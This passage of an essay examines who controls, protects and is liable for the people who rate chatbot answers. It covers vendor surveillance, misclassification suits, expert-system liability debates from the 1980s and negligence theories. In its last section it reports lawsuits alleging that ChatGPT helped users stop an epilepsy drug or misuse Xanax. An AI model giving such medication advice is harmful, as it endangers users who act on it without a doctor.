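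Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the company offers project-based contract work, which can pause or end as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The arrangement suits some raters. A playwright was making $10,000 a month, and a chemist had found jobs demonstrating poker and singing. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that many workers embrace the work because they believe training AI may be the only way to stay relevant. The union's report also acknowledges that workers value flexible, accessible work.

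### Who controls a monitored rater

Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software before she could start. The program Chris used, Insightful, timed him to the second and recorded everything he did on the computer. It could mark time as "unproductive", which the company could then deduct from his pay. If he did not type for a few minutes, it asked whether he had been working, even though reading two long replies carefully involves very little typing.

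European regulators now have a similar dispute before them. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Each is on behalf of one freelancer on the AI training platform Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Two complaints went to the Austrian authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities, because Scale has no main establishment in the EU and so no single lead regulator.

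The complaints make the same three allegations:

- **Tracking.** Up to 19 trackers follow raters as they work, and some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that researchers at DiPLab in Paris could rebuild the data into a video of a whole work session. noyb also alleges that information about raters reached companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook through advertising tools.
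- **Biometric checks.** Raters have to give identity documents and video of their faces to a verification firm, Persona, and repeat the check without being told why.
- **Access requests.** Raters asked Scale for the data it held about them, as the GDPR entitles them to do, and the company never answered.

noyb wants the regulators to consider fines and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Scale rejects the allegations. It told The Register that they are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. None of the regulators has ruled. Part of the dispute may turn on what consent is worth here, since under the GDPR people must give it freely, and a rater who declines may lose access to paid work. Scale could also argue that it has other legal grounds for some of the data, such as preventing fraud.

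Monitoring alone does not show that the vendor controls the work. Many freelancers who bill by the hour keep a log for their clients, and vendors have good reason to look for people who paste in a chatbot's answers or let someone else use their account. A freelancer who keeps a log can still decide how to spend her hours. She loses much of that choice when the vendor makes deductions for idle minutes, sets target times and threatens to remove her.

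A vendor can control a rater's pace closely and still leave the verdict to her. The pace may make no difference when two replies are easy to compare, but when the choice is hard, a rater in a hurry will probably go by whatever is quickest to judge, such as tone or length.

Close monitoring also makes it harder for the vendor to claim ignorance. If its records show that a rater spent forty seconds on two long replies about medication, and it still delivers her rating to the developer, it cannot easily say it believed she had read them. The same records could protect a careful rater who merely disagreed with a gold label, if someone checked them and she could get a copy. noyb's third allegation therefore matters to raters who want to contest a removal.

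### Employee or contractor

Vendors usually engage raters as independent contractors, who in theory decide for themselves when and how to work. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work.
- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
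- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The suits against Mercor argue that it fails parts A and C of the test. They allege that the company exerts "extraordinary control" and that it trains people for a new kind of work they cannot do off its platform. Part B is difficult for any vendor that sells raters' judgments, although a vendor could argue that it only introduces experts to clients. The test may not cover some experts. California exempts people practising certain licensed professions, including law, but it is debatable whether a lawyer who writes rubrics is practising law. For exempt workers, courts use an older test that weighs many factors, the most important being the right to control how the work is done.

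No court has yet used these cases to decide whether raters are employees or independent contractors. The suit against Scale AI began in San Francisco in December 2024. The plaintiff, Steve McKinney, alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce what it paid, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The law firm King & Siegel reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* that Scale has agreed to settle for that amount, which leaves the legal question open for other vendors.

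Surge AI has faced a similar suit since May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the company gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by misclassifying annotators. Three class actions against Mercor followed in the six months before March 2026. Misclassification cases in the industry are still open, according to Moneywise.

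Clarkson Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs against all three companies, lists what employees in California get and contractors do not: a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, prompt payment and expense reimbursement. These protections would make it easier for raters to refuse work, but employee status would not give them more say over their tasks, since an employer may direct its staff in ways that a client may not direct a contractor. Many of the people Dzieza met were already supervised like employees but lacked these protections. Under vicarious liability, employment status also affects who pays if a rater's carelessness injures someone.

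A win in California might also lead vendors to move the work elsewhere. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, points out that a vendor can replace raters with people in places with lower wages, whereas Uber drivers have to be in the city where they drive.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, takes a broader approach. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and it applies to platforms outside the EU if the people doing the work are inside it. Where the facts indicate direction and control under national law, the law must presume employment unless the platform proves otherwise. Close monitoring of the kind noyb describes could be one of those facts, though the directive leaves the details to each country.

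Several of its rules would help even a rater who is genuinely self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close her account, and the platform must give written reasons and reply to any request for a review within two weeks. It must also give workers a private way to contact one another, which Mercor removed on Nova. A "dash of death" in Europe would break several of these rules.

Spain has presumed since 2021 that delivery riders are employees, but that law does not cover people who rate chatbot answers at home. Belgium has had a broader presumption that covers platform work in general since 2023. Raters in a country that missed the directive's deadline generally cannot enforce it against a private company, and can only ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it.

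Most raters outside the EU would need an international rule. In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, agreed to draft a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final discussion for June 2026. The draft covered platform workers whatever their employment status. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and under the organization's usual terms it takes effect a year after two countries have done so. A convention adopted in June 2026 therefore could not protect any rater before mid-2027.

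### What raters may say, and to whom

Confidentiality clauses can reach well beyond trade secrets. In an account from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, a data worker who reviewed graphic content could not describe her job even to her psychotherapist. She told the therapist that she worked for a call centre, which made the counselling useless. When raters complained on Mercor's Reddit forum, the company representatives who moderate it quickly deleted their posts, so the raters set up two forums of their own.

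Secrecy also affects chatbot users. Much of what the public knows about the rater instructions at OpenAI and xAI comes from documents that reporters obtained. If every rater had kept quiet, users would have found it harder to tell whether a chatbot's political slant came from its raters or from the company that instructed them.

Whistleblower laws override some of these clauses. The EU's 2019 directive covers self-employed people and anyone working for a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, so a rater does not have to prove she is an employee. Cancelling her contract early because she made a report counts as retaliation. If she reasonably believed she had to disclose something to reveal a breach, the company cannot enforce a confidentiality clause against her for disclosing it. She may report to the company or to an authority, but the directive protects her if she goes to the press only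 in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

Her report also has to concern a breach of EU law in certain fields, including product safety, consumer protection and personal data. Breaches of the EU's AI Act also count. A rater who sees users' private details that the developer should have removed has a fairly clear case. A rater who thinks a chatbot is too cheerful about people stopping their antidepressants would first have to connect this to a legal duty.

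California protects contractors much less. Its general whistleblower law covers employees, so a rater whom a vendor has misclassified as a contractor might win protection, but only after persuading a court that she was an employee. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, is narrower. It protects a developer's employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would exclude most annotators even if the developer employed them. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors who worked on such risks.

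A federal law on trade secrets protects contractors from liability for revealing a trade secret when they report a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. It does not require the vendor to keep giving them work. A rater who knows her client only by a codename may also be unable to tell the official which company to investigate.

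## What was said of knowledge engineers and experts in the expert-system era

In the 1970s, Stanford University researchers built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. The doctors who supplied its medical knowledge knew what it was for. They attended weekly meetings with the programmers and watched the program work through patients' cases. If MYCIN had recommended the wrong drug and a patient had died, a lawyer might have blamed the doctor who supplied the rule, the knowledge engineer who wrote it down, the university, or the physician who followed the advice. American lawyers debated such cases through the late 1980s, although there were few real ones.

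### From an interview to a rule

Builders called the first stage knowledge acquisition. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited, defines it as the "transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise" from some source to a program. The source could be an expert, a textbook, a database or the builders' own experience. With an expert, the knowledge engineer would typically take a case, ask what the expert would do and why, and try to state the answer as a rule. One of MYCIN's rules ran roughly like this:

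IF the organism stains gram-positive, and it is round, and it grows in chains,
THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that the expert chose by judgment. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors:

combined factor = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

A second rule worth 0.4 would therefore raise 0.7 to 0.82. The formula never takes the total above 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

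An expert could easily pick the wrong number, but it seldom mattered. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the same book, reports that two of the researchers, Clancey and Cooper, tried a wide range of intervals for the certainty factors and found that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed. The content of the rules mattered more, so an expert who forgot to mention tuberculosis was more likely to have done harm than one who chose 0.7 where a colleague would have chosen 0.6.

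The builders then tested the rules. By 1973 they had run about a hundred cases of bacterial blood infection through MYCIN and revised the rules whenever they found a problem. Each revision was risky because a new rule could interact with old ones and spoil the advice on cases the program had handled well. The chapter recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after a change. A builder who skipped this step could introduce a dangerous error even if the expert's new rule was medically sound. Many expert systems never got beyond informal tests of this kind.

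### Several experts and the engineer's assumptions

MYCIN's builders expected any one specialist to supply only some of the rules, and they thought that writing rules down would show where specialists used different criteria. It was less clear how to handle those differences. A project could give one expert the final say. The builders of PROSPECTOR, a system for mineral exploration, more or less did this when they built the model of each type of ore deposit with a geologist who was an authority on it. This kept the rules consistent but left out other geologists' opinions.

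A project could also put conflicting rules into the program and combine them arithmetically. In MYCIN's original scheme, evidence of 0.6 for a conclusion and 0.4 against it gave a net score of 0.2. If the two numbers came from two experts, the result was weak support for the conclusion, a position neither expert held. Either expert could fairly disown that result, for much the same reason that an outvoted rater could disown the majority's verdict.

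In *Issues of Civil Liability Arising from the Use of Expert Systems*, a South African doctoral thesis, Alheit (1997) divides the work between the domain expert, who is responsible for the content of the knowledge, and the knowledge engineer, who interviews the expert, organises the knowledge and decides on its form. Alheit counts both as developers, usually alongside a software house that employs them or has a contract with them.

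In practice, content and form were hard to separate. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in AI laboratories from the mid-1980s, and in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) she argued that knowledge engineers' own assumptions shaped what went into their systems. The engineers tended to think of knowledge as a set of explicit rules in one person's head, which an interview could extract. They seldom watched experts at work, so the rules were likely to omit what experts did without thinking or worked out with colleagues. In *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), she described a system meant to inform migraine patients that instead presented the physicians' view of migraine as if it were neutral.

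Forsythe's evidence comes from a few laboratories and can't show how often an engineer's assumption changed a piece of advice. But it does make Alheit's division less useful for assigning blame, because an expert could approve every rule on the screen without noticing what the engineer had never asked about.

### Eight specialists and ten patients

Even experts who had said everything they knew could disagree about the right answer, as MYCIN's builders discovered almost by accident. In two early studies, specialists approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice. This disappointed the builders, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve it in at least 90% of cases before any hospital used it. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to resent it. One commented that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is."

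Yu, Fagan and colleagues described the third study in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions in random order. The team hid the prescribers' identities from them, including the fact that one was a program.

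| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
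| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, with only two more acceptable ratings out of 80 than the best human. The judges accepted barely half of what the Stanford faculty prescribed. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, as had four of the judges. The other four wanted to give chloramphenicol as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

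Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, re-examined the 800 ratings. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two judges picked at random agreed only 59.1% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. Since they accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, chance would give about 50% agreement, which puts kappa at roughly 0.18. That is lower than the equivalent figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators in 2022, though the physician had picked these cases because they were hard. Letsinger looked for explanations such as stricter judges, rival schools of thought or a few troublesome cases, but none accounted for much of the disagreement. He also found 37 inconsistent ratings, in which a judge either rejected a treatment identical to their own or rated the same treatment differently for the same patient. Some judges had apparently considered doses, although the researchers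 had told them to consider only the choice of drug.

The disagreement would help an expert sued for negligence, because the patient would have to show that the expert had fallen below the standard of a reasonable specialist, and half of these specialists would have testified in favor of the penicillin rule. It would help less if the expert's rule had overlooked tuberculosis.

MYCIN's builders also had to decide what "correct" meant. They considered judging it by the organism the laboratory eventually found or by whether the patient recovered, but good treatment sometimes fails and bad treatment sometimes succeeds. So they counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. This standard was reasonable, but the builders chose it, and it would not help a patient harmed by an error that MYCIN and the experts shared.

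### George Cole's warning

On 10 December 1987 George Cole, a lawyer in Menlo Park, California, wrote to an online discussion group for AI researchers about who would be liable when an expert system gave bad advice. His example was an investor called Joe and the stock market crash that October. Cole (1987), in *Expert System Liability*, predicted that Joe's lawyer would realise the law was unclear about who was liable and so would sue everybody involved.

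Cole thought that a defendant might still win the suit, because Joe might have caused his own loss. Joe may have told the program he planned to invest for 15 years. In that case, the crash might have been a temporary setback that he turned into a loss by selling at the bottom.

Cole doubted that the experts could rely on the company to shield them from liability. Professionals, whom he defined as "holders of a semi-monopoly", probably could not escape all personal liability. The others might have to ask the company to indemnify them, and whether it was obliged to do so would depend partly on their employment contracts, if they had any.

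Cole distinguished a knowledge engineer's ordinary programming errors from flaws in the design, then raised a harder case in between. Suppose a program includes all the financial ratios but has no rule for "market psychology", the mood that makes investors panic. The engineer may not know that traders pay attention to it, and the expert, who does know, may not realise that a computer needs a rule for it. Cole asked whose job it was to notice the gap, and whether anyone had told the experts that the computer would do more than calculate. An expert who expected it only to calculate would have had no reason to mention market psychology.

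### Two court cases about bad information

The nearest thing to an answer that Cole could offer was section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of American law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Under section 552, someone who supplies false information is liable if:

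- they supplied it in the course of their business, profession or employment, or in a transaction in which they had a financial interest;
- they supplied it to guide other people in business transactions;
- those people lost money because they justifiably relied on it; and
- the supplier failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.

A paid expert could easily meet the first condition. But the section covers only financial loss, so it would fit Joe's case better than that of a patient with meningitis. Section 311 of the Restatement covers careless information that leads to physical injury.

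Cole contrasts two Illinois cases. In *Black, Jackson and Simmons Insurance Brokerage v. IBM* (1982), an insurance broker's section 552 claim against IBM failed. The state court read "in the course of his business" strictly and noted that IBM had sold the broker hardware and software for processing information. IBM had supplied a tool, and the broker had used it to produce the information. The broker also made other claims, including one for breach of warranty.

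In *Independent School District No. 454 v. Statistical Tabulating Corporation* (1973), a statistical bureau had miscalculated figures that a Minnesota school district relied on for insurance. The school had too little cover when it burned down. The district had no direct contract with the bureau, but a federal court in Illinois allowed it to sue for negligence anyway. According to Cole, the court suggested considering:

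- whether the supplier had guaranteed that the information was correct;
- whether it knew that the injured party would rely on the information;
- whether its potential liability would extend only to a small group;
- whether it had failed to send the injured party a correction;
- how undesirable it would be for an innocent party to bear the cost of someone else's professional mistake; and
- whether liability would encourage suppliers to take precautions.

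An expert system resembles both cases, because the seller supplies software, as IBM did, and the software produces advice, as the bureau produced figures. A domain expert looks more like the bureau, since she supplies information for a living and knows somebody will rely on it. But the bureau calculated figures for a known building, while the expert supplies a general rule that the program will apply to people she will never hear of. The factor about a small group would weigh heavily in her favour, because a mistake in a widely sold program could expose her to claims from thousands of strangers.

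### The physician in between

Steven Frank (1988) wrote in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* that most developers were safer from liability than they feared, because a human professional would usually stand between the program and the public. He started from the distinction between products and services. Providers of services were liable only for negligence, but makers and sellers of products faced stricter liability because they could spread the cost of an injury over all their customers by raising prices.

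Courts had not decided whether software that injured someone was a product or a service. Frank expected the answer to depend on how closely the supplier worked with the customer. Building an expert system for one hospital would look like a service, since the builder had to spend a long time immersed in the hospital's work. If the builder then sold copies to other hospitals, those copies might look like products, even if they contained the same expert's rules.

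Frank thought that if a physician's independent judgment came between the program's advice and the patient, it would probably break the legal chain of causation from the developer to the injury. A physician who blamed the computer for a wrong treatment would be admitting that he had let it act as the doctor. In Frank's view, a profession that keeps everyone else from practising has to accept complete responsibility for professional misjudgment in return.

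Frank thought the physician would have difficulty recovering the money from the developer. The physician had lost only money, so courts would normally require proof of negligence. A wrong diagnosis by the program would not prove negligence, because the law doesn't expect doctors to be right every time either. A developer who had debugged the program carefully and warned of its limits would have a good defence. Frank was more worried about programs that controlled manufacturing without independent human supervision, since no human judgment would come between an error and an injury.

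Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, accepted that physicians would often be liable, but argued that a patient hurt by a manufacturing defect in a mass-produced program should be able to sue its maker without proving negligence. For design errors, Mortimer would have required that proof. In Mortimer's view, turning an expert's reasoning into rules was part of the design, whereas a typing error made while encoding the rules was a manufacturing defect. Cases over the mistakes of experts and knowledge engineers would therefore be the hardest to win, since the patient might have to find one mistake among thousands of items in the program and show that someone had been negligent in making it. Mortimer also acknowledged that it could be almost impossible to tell whether a feature of the program was deliberate or an oversight.

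Mortimer considered the manufacturer and the doctor or hospital the likely defendants, and the article concentrates on them. Mortimer also anticipated programs that people would use at home with no doctor present. Such a program might recommend an antihistamine to someone with breathing trouble without first asking about asthma, thyroid disease or diabetes, just as Reply A in the medication task asked no questions.

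### Everyone else who might be liable

Cannataci (1989), in *Law, liability and expert systems*, examined the liability of people who contributed to an expert system, as well as those who sold or used it, under both professional malpractice and product liability. He thought legislators might restrict lawsuits to avoid discouraging people from creating such systems. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, warned businesses that knowledge engineers, domain experts and users were all "potentially subject to legal scrutiny". They expected that courts might begin to see expert systems as bodies of knowledge and experience rather than as passive software, and they set out precautions companies could take.

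In *Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1990), a law journal article of about a hundred pages, Cole wrote that the changes in computing so far were "minuscule compared to those soon to be realized". John Kingston's survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2016), credits Gerstner's *Liability Issues with Artificial Intelligence Software* (Santa Clara Law Review, 1993) with suggesting that a program sold as an expert should meet the standard of an expert, or at least of a professional. On that view, the vendor of a medical program could not defend itself by pointing out that its programmers knew no medicine.

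People building these systems were still unsure whom to blame. In September 1992 David Chesney asked an online group to imagine that he had interviewed an expert and built an air traffic control system, that a controller had followed its advice, and that a plane had crashed. He asked whether the expert, the knowledge engineer or the controller was responsible. Schuette (1992), in *Re: Legality of Expert Systems*, replied without choosing between them. He said the US Food and Drug Administration had been thinking about when medical software counts as a device, and he suggested licensing people in the field, "so you have something you can remove". He also wondered when a hospital would lose a lawsuit for not using a program that would have caught an obvious dosing error.

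### Why courts refused "computer malpractice"

Licensing mattered because American courts used it to decide who could commit malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The professional standard of care is usually higher than the ordinary one and easier to prove, because the profession has often written it down. Kaner, a lawyer who also worked in software quality, adds in his mid-1990s paper *Computer Malpractice* that professionals often cannot rely on contract terms that limit what they must pay.

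The leading case was *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp.* (1979). An NCR salesman had studied Chatlos's business and advised it to buy an NCR computer, which never performed several of the functions NCR had promised. The federal court in New Jersey held NCR liable for breach of contract but, in a footnote, refused to recognise "a new tort called 'computer malpractice'". It reasoned that an activity does not carry greater liability simply because it is technical and important to business, and it found no sound precedent for saying otherwise.

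Later courts gave a fuller explanation. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the court held that clients place unusual trust in professionals because of their ethical codes and state licensing. Nobody who hires a computer consultant has the same grounds for trust. Kaner lists five widely quoted marks of a profession:

- long training;
- a code of ethics stricter than the ordinary standards of the market;
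- a system for disciplining members who break the code;
- a commitment to social responsibility above personal gain; and
- a licence to practise.

Knowledge engineers had the training expected of a profession but few of its other features. Courts generally refused to recognize computer malpractice, though there were exceptions. In 1986 an Indiana court held a company to the standard of a skilled programmer because it had claimed expertise it knew it lacked. Kaner counts between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the United States, depending on which cases are included.

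The refusal protected programmers from a higher standard, but courts still allowed claims for breach of contract and ordinary negligence. A doctor who supplied medical rules still belonged to a profession that could be sued for malpractice, but a patient would have had trouble bringing that claim against her. Mortimer explains that a malpractice claim normally requires that the doctor agreed to treat the patient and the patient agreed to the treatment. An expert who had only talked to a knowledge engineer had no such agreement with the patient.

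### Whether any expert ever paid

In Kaner's review of the main American cases, no court held a domain expert or knowledge engineer personally liable for an expert system's advice. The computer suppliers were firms such as NCR, Sperry and Wang, and most disputes were about business machines that did not work. Kaner notes that employees who program or test software are rarely sued individually. The review covers only malpractice claims and would not include private settlements, so it cannot prove that no expert ever paid a claim.

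The closest thing to a personal penalty that Kaner describes is a 1985 Internal Revenue Service ruling. It held that someone who writes and sells a program that does more than mechanical work on a tax return can count as a tax preparer, and the IRS can fine tax preparers for negligence.

Courts had few opportunities to decide the matter. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, points out that MYCIN went unused when its builders moved it to the hospital wards, and that most of the celebrated systems never got much further than the laboratory. He embraced the idea early but soon turned against it, and he probably understates its successes. Mortimer mentions PUFF, a descendant of MYCIN that a San Francisco hospital used to diagnose lung disease, and the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment relied for years on an expert system that checked customers' orders. But a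 mistake in an order mostly cost Digital Equipment money, and physicians were on hand where PUFF was used. Leith adds that fear of liability helped discourage companies from selling advisory systems to the public, which kept the riskiest cases out of court.

### Experts then and raters now

Expert systems and trained models both depend on judgments about which experts disagree, so somebody has to decide whose judgment counts. Anyone who manages raters today would find the 1979 evaluation familiar. The other similarities hold less consistently.

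If MYCIN gave bad advice about streptococcus, its builders could list the rules it had used and correct the faulty one. They could not always tell whether the expert had misspoken or the engineer had misunderstood, but a person had approved the rule's wording. An annotator leaves no such rule, and nobody can trace a model's reply to her click. A psychiatrist who writes a rubric is much closer to MYCIN's experts, because her criteria are explicit and someone can check them for omissions. But MYCIN applied its rules directly to each patient, whereas a rubric is only used to grade answers during training, and the finished model may behave in ways the rubric doesn't describe.

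Stanley Cohen, one of the specialists who worked on MYCIN, co-wrote the 1979 paper, whose acknowledgments also name 13 infectious-disease specialists. Their reputations gave them a reason to be careful, and a plaintiff's lawyer would have known whom to sue. Most raters are unknown outside the vendor. Their anonymity protects them from lawsuits, but it also denies careful raters credit and prevents users from finding out whether a doctor was involved in the medical answers.

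**Knowledge of the purpose.** Cole worried that experts might not know what the program would do with their knowledge. That was a possibility in 1987 and is now ordinary practice on projects with codenames. An expert who had spent months on MYCIN would have found it hard to plead ignorance, but a rater often can. However, the eight judges in 1979 did not know that they were rating a computer. The researchers had a good reason to deceive them, because earlier judges had apparently held the computer to a stricter standard. Hiding which model wrote a reply can also make a rater's judgment fairer, but it doesn't require hiding that the ratings will train a product that gives medical advice.

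MYCIN's experts had more bargaining power than some raters of AI models have. For the second MYCIN study, specialists received a small honorarium for judging 15 cases, and some took more than a year to return their forms. The builders then made the next study shorter. A rater who took a year would lose the work, and if a vendor's task proves too long for the time allowed, the vendor may shorten the time instead of the task. MYCIN's experts also had university posts and could have walked out of a project they thought dangerous. A radiologist who rates answers in the evenings is in much the same position, but a laid-off copywriter is not. Cole's point about indemnity is also unfavorable to raters, since many are contractors and cannot count on the protection an employment contract might give.

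The old debate fits chatbots worst in its assumption that a professional would stand between the program and the patient. Frank thought it doubtful that AI programs would reach consumers directly any time soon, partly because of their cost and partly because the professions would defend their territory. He was right about MYCIN, which only ever advised doctors. Chatbots answer patients directly, and a user who decides to stop an antidepressant may never mention it to a doctor. In that case no physician's judgment breaks the causal chain between the model and the injury, so the argument that protected developers in 1988 no longer covers them. Present-day courts must decide how far product liability law fills the gap. The rater's position changes less, because the developer still stands between her and the patient, and her link to the patient is weaker than that of an expert who dictated the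 rule.

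## Who is legally liable when a trained model does harm

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking the drug that controlled her seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she cut her daily lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. The parents also allege that the chatbot in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing her tapering schedule, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The court has not yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death.

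The medication task could lead to a similar lawsuit. Suppose the annotator chose Reply A, the developer trained a model on her choice, and a user in California who got a similar reply stopped taking an antidepressant and was badly hurt. Suppose also that the user's lawyer somehow learned the annotator's name.

### Suing the rater

California law generally requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others, including strangers, but courts make exceptions for whole classes of cases. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), they have weighed how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to it, how morally blameworthy the conduct was, whether liability would prevent future harm, how heavy a burden liability would impose, and who could insure against the risk. Bad medical answers foreseeably hurt people, which favors the user, but nearly all the other factors favor the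 rater. Several companies make decisions between her rating and the injury, someone earning $15 an hour is unlikely to have insurance against such a claim, and making her pay would do less to prevent the next injury than making the developer pay. A court would probably find that she owed the user no duty.

The user's lawyer might try a narrower rule from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Someone hired to do work that she should recognise as necessary for other people's safety can owe those people reasonable care. The rule applies only if her carelessness increased the danger, if she took over a duty that her client owed them, or if someone relied on her. Lawyers have used it against safety inspectors. An annotator comparing two replies for helpfulness has not agreed to inspect them for safety, but a pharmacist hired by the developer to catch dangerous advice about medicines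 arguably has.

If the user established that the annotator owed a duty of care, the court would next consider **breach** by comparing her with a reasonable person in her position, with the same few minutes and the same instructions. Following instructions is good evidence of reasonable care, especially if they steered her towards the choice she made. It is not a complete defence, because a reasonable person would refuse an obviously dangerous order.

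A pending case suggests how that could happen. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after combining Xanax, kratom and alcohol, sued OpenAI and Altman. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the Xanax for nausea. Their complaint blames the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, the complaint says those rules told the model to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to sound "judgmental" or "preachy". If the annotator in the medication task had been given a rule like that, they could answer that they marked down the preachy warning because the developer asked them to, a defense that a rater who clicked at random would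 not have.

The rater may struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, even if she did not know whose model she was training or whether the public would use it. The law generally asks whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Anyone who reads a message about stopping an antidepressant can see roughly what could go wrong. The developer's decision to release the model would not necessarily break the chain of causation either, because companies buy ratings in order to release models.

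The rater's best defence is causation. The user has to prove that the harm probably would not have happened without her carelessness. In the earlier example with a thousand raters, switching one vote raised the share of cautious replies from 30% to 30.1% at one training setting. No court could conclude from so small a change that her click probably caused the harm.

Causation is harder to assign when many raters act together. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts gives the example of three people who carelessly lean on a car at the edge of a mountain road and send it over, when the weight of any two would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the car would have fallen without them. The Restatement treats all three as causes anyway, because otherwise nobody would be. Seven careless raters who outvoted three colleagues are in much the same position, since six votes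 would have been enough.

However, the same Restatement exempts anyone whose part in such a group was trivial. California has a similar rule, under which the conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state's supreme court said that an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part does not count. The user could reply that asbestos victims need only show that a company's product added to their risk, not identify the fibre that made them ill. But each exposure to asbestos adds to the dose, whereas other raters' clicks on cautious replies can cancel this rater's clicks. The user would have a stronger argument against a psychiatrist whose rubric alone decided how the developer graded answers about antidepressants.

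### Suing the vendor or the developer

A claim against the vendor avoids some of these difficulties. The vendor assigns the tasks, so a jury could fault it for sending medical questions to people with no medical training, or for delivering a rating that its own software recorded as taking forty seconds. The vendor's whole batch of ratings is also more likely than a single rating to have changed the model. The user would still have to show that a data supplier owed a duty to the users of someone else's product, and the vendor would argue that the developer specified the work, accepted it and chose how to use it.

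The developer is the party least able to deny that it owed the user a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. It offered the chatbot to the public, and the medication pair in its training data shows that it expected questions about medicines. Its records of instructions, tests and complaints would show whether it took reasonable care. It can still contest causation and argue that the user was partly to blame for not asking a doctor.

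Developers dispute that they owe a duty when another person's decision comes between the model's output and the harm. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence does not fit the medication case well, because the user told the chatbot exactly what they intended to do.

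A California law in force since January 2026 bars a developer from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still dispute causation or argue that other people were at fault, so a rater's conduct could become an issue in the case even if nobody sues her. In California negligence cases, each defendant pays for losses such as pain and suffering only in proportion to its own share of fault, and the jury can assign shares to people who are not in court. A developer could therefore ask the jury to assign some of the fault to the vendor, or even to careless raters. It would have to prove their fault, and the jury might think less of the company for trying.

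### Who pays for a careless rater

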